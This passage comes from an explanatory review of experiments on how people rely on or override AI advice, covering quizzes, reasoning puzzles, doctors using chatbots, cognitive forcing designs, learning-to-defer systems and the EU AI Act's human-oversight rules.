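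People in these groups lost nothing for a wrong answer, so declining to answer had no advantage over guessing. Three of the experiments therefore also included groups who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the second of these three experiments, which had 843 participants and reminded the paid groups of the payment rule with every question.

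| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Model available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No model, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Model available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Having money at stake made people more careful with the model. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But judging from these figures, they still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without the model lost about half a cent. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the model's answer appeared automatically.

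This design cannot show the net effect of advice that is usually right. Someone who replaces "I don't know" with an answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will usually benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether good advice reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. They also tried the questions on three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but were often right on the others. A person with a current chatbot would probably have done much better than these participants.

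### When the model is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants worked on seven questions that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is well behind today's best. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

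The first experiment was run in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without the AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

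Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from handing over one step of a task, as people do with a calculator. But they counted every answer that matched the AI's as a case of following it, and some participants would have answered "10 cents" without the AI.

*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but this figure covers only the questions on which they chose to consult the AI. Across all the questions where the AI's answer was wrong, participants consulted it and adopted its answer about 42% of the time.

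Unlike the film questions, this experiment allows a rough estimate of the net effect. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the questions and people go on treating it in the same way, then

accuracy with the AI = q × 71.0% + (1 − q) × 31.5%

With *q* at one half, the result is 51%, better than the 45.8% that people managed alone. The break-even value of *q* is about 36%. By this estimate, even an AI that was wrong most of the time could have helped these participants slightly, because they made so many mistakes without it.

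People who do well alone have more to lose by using an AI. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback, and adopted slightly more of its right ones. But they also did much better without help, and 64.2% of them correctly answered the one question they did without the AI. Their accuracy was 45.5% when the AI was wrong and 81.0% when it was right, so the AI would have had to be right about 53% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

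The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right than people without a limit, but they consulted the AI no more often and adopted about the same share of its wrong answers (72% against 75%). This does not support the Bath team's proposal that time pressure makes people hand over more of their thinking.

### Quiz teams with two AI partners

People who know a subject well and have already given their own answer can do far better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with two AI partners each. On the questions that tested their use of advice, each team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The 16 AIs ran on now-old models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and answered between 30% and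 80% of the questions correctly.

The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, up from 42.8% for their first answers. This was also higher than the 59.4% they would have scored by picking one of the two AIs at random, and the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs' answers. They missed correct help in 3.9% of opportunities, and they gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The 1.7% is low partly because, on many of those questions, no AI suggested a wrong answer.

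Agreement caused many of the remaining errors. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. Two chatbots built on the same or similar models may well share their mistakes, so their agreement can mislead. The confidence scores were little use for settling disputes, since teams were right 52.3% of the time when they followed them.

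The teams also learned to choose better when their two AIs disagreed, picking the right answer 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later. They had several advantages over the participants in the other experiments: expertise, a first answer of their own, a second AI for comparison, and a chance to see how each AI performed. Gor and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so the study doesn't show which mattered most.

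### What does the wording do?

The film and reasoning experiments didn't compare fluent answers with bare ones, so they don't show that fluency is what persuades people. Kim and colleagues did make that comparison. Their 308 online participants answered hard factual questions with help from Theta, an invented chatbot. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in mid-2024 with GPT-4o and Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models. Half of the answers were right. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

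The second and third columns of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show how accurate participants would be with a chatbot that is right 50% or 90% of the time, if they treated its answers the same way.

| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy, chatbot right 50% | Accuracy, chatbot right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
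| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more, while sources made them follow right answers more and wrong ones less. But people often followed bare answers too, so the explanatory prose accounts for only part of their reliance on the answers. They followed bare wrong answers more than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and many participants would have given the wrong answer anyway. The last two columns show that sources alone work best with a poor chatbot, while adding an explanation to the sources works better with a good one.

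Links let people verify an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may exist because more careful people clicked more often. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources tended to be accurate.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants followed the self-contradicting answers less often than the consistent wrong ones, but still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3%. Such contradictions may become a rarer warning sign as models improve.

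A chatbot could instead say how sure it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between a model's internal confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. Suppose a model's internal probabilities give an answer a 60% chance of being right, but it writes "The answer is skin, because..." and readers think the answer is 90% likely to be right. The gap is 30 points. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence would close it, provided this confidence is a good guide to accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments tested highlighting doubtful passages or adding phrases of uncertainty, and only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately.

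Experts can also misread citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question, then saw an answer from the model Llama 4 Scout with the passages it cited. They judged whether the passages supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

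| Doctors' view of the citations | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors were right to pay attention to citations, because the model was correct on 93% of the questions where most of them saw support and on 66% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors who had the correct answer usually gave it up. That result comes from only 23 cases, and the citations were not assigned at random. A doctor who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in them.

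### Doctors with a chatbot

Most trials with doctors have found that a language model helps them somewhat, but that doctors using the model score no better than the model alone. The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Both groups could also use their normal reference tools. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

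Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the researchers had refined the instructions for its solo attempt, while the doctors wrote their own questions, and more than half of them had used such tools less than once a month or never. The gap therefore doesn't show that the doctors saw answers worth 92% and rejected them. Missing entries earned no points, so GPT-4 may also have gained by filling in every part of the form. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. The usual explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors sticking to their first impressions, are still hypotheses.

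Later trials found clearer benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients, half of them with GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 customised to work with a doctor on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the model improved doctors' scores in both trials, but doctors using it took longer in the first trial and did not clearly outperform the model alone in either. In dermatology, doctors' accuracy also rose with Llama 4 Scout's help, from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time. Llama 4 is weaker than GPT-5. Without a search tool, it correctly answered 51% of questions from recent case reports, compared with 77% for GPT-5.

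Wu and colleagues studied what doctors did with suggestions from a more recent model, GPT-5.4, although stronger models have since appeared. Each of 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice, two with GPT-5.4, two with any tool they liked and two without AI. Access to AI raised their scores modestly, but some doctors never used it, and those who did exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4.

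Using only part of a model's answer is under-reliance, but it differs from rejecting a prediction. A doctor can agree with everything in a long answer and still copy only half of it into her plan. She may think that some items, such as advice on follow-up visits, don't need writing down, and the scoring would count these as omissions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM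 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 23 points, so the training didn't fully protect the doctors. But every doctor in the trial had received the training and had access to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, or whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. The trial also planted errors in half of the cases, which is far more often than a good current model would make them. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, though doctors might also be less alert to them.

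*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of these trials used written cases. In a live consultation, however, the doctor is still gathering facts when the advice arrives, so her questions to the patient depend partly on the model's suggestions.

Planted errors also differ from the mistakes that models most often make in medicine. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems alone, the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. A doctor could check every sentence of such an answer, find nothing wrong, and still not notice the missing test unless she had thought of it herself.

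## Which designs help people override only when they should?

Few designs help people both follow more of a model's correct predictions and override more of its wrong ones. Most improve one but worsen the other. Making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. Systems that give a person only the cases where she is likely to do better than the model avoid part of this problem, but researchers have tested them mostly in simulations.

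A design that helps people override wrong predictions can be worth using even if it also leads them to override some correct ones. But because a good model is usually right, a small increase in the share of correct predictions people override can cancel the benefit of a much larger increase in the share of wrong ones they override.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people as they decide, so that they reason about the case rather than go with a quick impression. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general opinion of whether it is competent.

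The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

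The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The researchers did not report the third column, but its values can be estimated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| What participants had | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
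| A forcing design | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without an AI did, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it improves overall accuracy only when 19 × (1 − *q*) > 5 × *q*, where *q* is the share of suggestions that are right. This holds when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The 5 is a rough estimate, so the true limit could be quite different.

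The three forcing designs did about equally well. They had less effect on the full task, in which people had to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Over-reliance on that task fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks a design by user satisfaction may let more errors through. A researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such interruptions more readily than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

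Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, a person's motivation to think hard. Forcing helped people high in this trait more than people low in it, mainly on the harder, full task. On that task, accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the 3% to 6% rise could be chance. On the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

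### Do the gains from forcing hold up?

Later tests have had mixed results. In a face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose whether to see the model's advice, and they asked for it on about 27% of the pairs of faces. Compared with always showing the advice, giving people this choice slightly lowered their accuracy when the model was right. It seemed to raise their accuracy when the model was wrong, but that gain was not statistically significant, and the model was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. When people asked for advice, they tended to follow it, but on many of the other pairs they did not ask for advice that would have helped them.

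*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to force participants to think more carefully did not reduce the bias that participants picked up from AI recommendations, particularly among those who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking (low "need for cognition").

A design's effect also depends on the kind of thinking it prompts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One prompt was to find the plan's unstated assumptions, and another was to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed. The first reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, although participants thought the second was more helpful. Combining the two had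 no clear benefit and may have been worse than using one.

Another approach is to leave out part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Perhaps full explanations made these answers easier to check, so leaving part of them out gave people more work without reducing over-reliance further.

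Professionals who answer first still adopt some wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. It rose about 3 points after correct advice and fell about 7 points after wrong advice.

Clinicians were better at choosing when to follow the AI in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where they made a diagnosis before seeing its recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted its recommendation in 395 of these. The accepted recommendations were right 96% of the time. When clinicians rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases. Together, these results imply that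 they accepted at least 84% of the recommendations that would have corrected a mistake. They also gave up 13 correct diagnoses after the AI disagreed. These figures don't show how much diagnosing first helped, because a good AI helps people under most designs.

### Choosing what advice to show

A designer can also hide the predictions that harm people's decisions most. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did better when they saw the AI's very low probabilities but worse when they saw its intermediate ones, so a hospital could show only the very low ones. But radiologists might soon work out what a missing prediction means and start to treat it as a warning.

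Withholding the model's prediction makes particular sense when the system has passed a case to a person because the model is weak on it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people still saw the prediction on such cases. It anchored their judgement, although it deserved the least weight on these cases.

Even a recommendation that is always right can be bad advice if people follow it only some of the time. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows this for decisions made in sequence. In an invented example with the same structure as the paper's, a doctor's usual treatment cures 70 patients in 100. A new drug cures 80 if she raises the dose after a week, but only 20 if she doesn't. The best decisions are to prescribe the new drug and then raise the dose. But her habit is to prescribe the usual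 treatment and leave doses alone, so if she follows only the first recommendation, she cures 20 patients in 100 instead of 70.

Suppose the model recommends the best decision at each step. She follows each recommendation with probability *p* and otherwise does what she is used to. Then

cures per 100 = p × [80p + 20(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × 70

| Share of recommendations she follows | Cures if the model recommends the new drug | Cures if it recommends the usual treatment |
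|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 70 |
| 90% | 73.6 | 70 |
| 80% | 68.4 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 |

If a doctor follows 80% of a model's recommendations, her patients do worse than they would without the model, because she sometimes starts a new drug and then forgets the dose. The model should recommend the drug only if she follows more than five-sixths (about 83%) of its advice. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own numerical example, the threshold is 95%. They prove that the harm from departing from recommendations has no upper limit, even when people rarely do so.

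One method finds the recommendations that work best at a given rate of compliance. Using it requires knowing what people do when they don't comply, and assuming that they are no more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one. It therefore limits the harm from poor overrides, but doesn't make people better at deciding when to override.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a field study in which researchers adjusted recommendations in a simpler way. An algorithm at the Chinese retailer Alibaba recommended a box for each order, but did not account for goods that fold or compress. The researchers changed its recommendation for orders where a worker was more than 50% likely to reject it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The company could use workers' overrides to find and improve weak recommendations instead of pressing workers to comply.

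Overrides can help in some parts of a job and hurt in others. Merchants at a car parts retailer overrode about 71% of a tool's recommendations, which lowered profitability by 5.8% on average. Their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales but lowered them on products with declining sales. The growing products had less sales history for the tool to learn from. Such a retailer could let merchants override freely on new products and ask for a reason on old ones. A cap on how far people can adjust a forecast is less precise, since it limits good corrections as much as bad ones.

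### Choosing who decides

*Learning to defer* removes the person's choice in some cases by training a model either to answer or to pass the case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method as an improvement on *rejection learning*, in which a model passes a case to a person whenever its confidence is low. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but it should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

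Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for this choice. The case goes to the person if

person's expected error + cost of asking < model's expected error

The penalty for asking a person reflects things like their time, and is measured in the same units as errors. A penalty of 5 points means that asking is as bad as raising the chance of a mistake by 5 points. The cases below are invented.

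| Model's expected error | Person's expected error | Cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 5 points | The person (15 is less than 25) |
| 25% | 10% | 20 points | The model (30 is more than 25) |
| 40% | 45% | 5 points | The model, although it is often wrong |
| 5% | 1% | 5 points | The model, although the person is better |

The admissions officer would no longer have to decide when to trust the model, which people do poorly in most experiments. The system would make that choice instead, so it has to learn about her as well as the applicants. Each training example must include the facts of the case, the right answer and the person's decision. A college doesn't know the right answer for applicants it rejected, so it would have the same selective labels problem as researchers who study judges.

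Mozannar and Sontag treat passing a case to a person as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the model for answering correctly, and also for passing on cases that the person got right. Because the model learns to answer and to pass at the same time, it can concentrate on cases that the person finds hard. This helps most when data are scarce. In one test on photographs, a simulated expert knew five of ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the model and expert together were right on 70% of images when one model learned both tasks, and on 62% when separate models learned them.

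They also tested the method with simulated annotators whose mistakes were modeled on those of real people. The annotators alone were right on 95.2% of images, and the combined system was right on 96.3%. The model classified about half of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those. The researchers had people's answers for only 5,000 training images, so they trained another model to predict people's errors on the remaining 50,000. A hospital could do the same to avoid paying doctors to label every scan.

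A combined system can be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag tested an older method on tweets that might contain abuse, using a simulated moderator. The method passes a tweet to the moderator whenever the moderator seems more likely than the model to be right. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The moderator's gap was 3 points, but the gap for the two together was 45.

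### When the person changes

The rule relies on an estimate of the person's error, and that estimate can go out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis leaves out changes in experts' behaviour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Suppose the admissions officer's error is 10% in the morning and 30% by late afternoon, while the model's is 25% all day. A system that uses only her average of 20% will keep sending her cases after her error exceeds the model's.

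Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that considers the time and the expert's recent record. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary deferral when tested on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted like that of three real annotators. The gains were similar when the researchers used the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing how each annotator's accuracy usually changed over a session. Removing all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

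Such a system can assess the expert's performance only from the cases it passes to her. If it stops passing her cases because she seems tired, it can't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still passing her an occasional case. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor staff, and that the model takes on more cases when it estimates that the person is unreliable, which reduces oversight if the model is at fault. They therefore want experts to keep the power to override it. They have not tested the system with working clinicians or moderators.

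Deferral can also make people less accurate by changing the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues found that three deferral methods tended to pass people cases of kinds that were rare in the training data. About 3% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed on a tenth of all scans, they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. In tests on galaxy images, a category the researchers had made rare in training could make up about 90% of the cases passed on.

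To test how this affects people, the researchers asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. When half of the galaxies were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% of them correctly. The images came from the same pool, so harder pictures don't explain the difference. Participants were also worse at recognising galaxies that weren't smooth when those made up most of their images.

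The researchers compare this to students who start to doubt themselves when the answer to six exam questions in a row is B. In the lopsided groups, participants who gave a different answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, but the drop in accuracy is a problem for deferral whatever caused it. If the officer's 10% error rate was measured on a normal mix of applicants, it may rise once the system sends her mostly one kind of applicant. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven.

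### Teaching people where a model fails

Knowing where a model makes mistakes is much more useful than knowing only that it makes them. Suppose the admissions officer is right about 70% of applicants of every kind, and her model is right about 80 of 100. Ten of the model's 20 errors are among the 15 applicants from countries that rarely appear in its data. If she learns this and judges those 15 herself, she will get about 10.5 of them right instead of the model's 5, and the total will rise from 80 to about 85.5. If she learns only that the model makes mistakes and judges 15 random applicants herself, the total will fall to about 78.5.

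In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases, in tasks that included spotting fake reviews and classifying birds. These descriptions could improve accuracy both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. Most forcing designs don't do both. But somebody first has to find the groups where the AI does badly, and people have to recognise when a case belongs to one.

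General warnings have a more limited use. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical decisions in which warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias into their own judgements. That matters because the people in von Felten's experiment gradually picked up a model's bias towards dengue. But Skitka's students knew that their flight aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions, and 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors.

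People may learn things from practice that they can't learn from a warning. The quiz teams became much better at choosing between two AIs during a tournament in which they could see how each performed. Evidence that outcome feedback helps more generally is still weak. What people learn about a model's weak spots can also become outdated, because an update can fix an old fault and introduce a new one. Staff who remember the old fault will then override good predictions.

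### The legal right to override

Lawmakers often require that a person be able to override an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

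The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Companies must already take measures to help their staff understand AI.

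In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. About 90% of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they could override, which supports his first point.

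Defenders of these rules can reply that overrides have purposes other than raising average accuracy. A person who can reverse a decision can also hear an appeal, give reasons and answer for the result. She may also be the only one able to act when the software breaks, as child welfare workers in Allegheny County did when a fault made some scores too low. Suppose overrides lose an agency 5 correct decisions in each month when its model works and save 100 in each month when it is broken. Allowing overrides then increases the total number of correct decisions if the model is broken in more than one month out of 21. The agency could do better still by checking the model's inputs automatically to catch such faults early.

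The reply justifies letting people override a model, but not using a bad model because people can override it. It also doesn't help a worker who has thirty seconds per case or needs a supervisor's permission to disagree. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports their planned oversight. An agency could gather some of that evidence by giving its staff past cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and counting the errors they catch and the correct predictions they reject.
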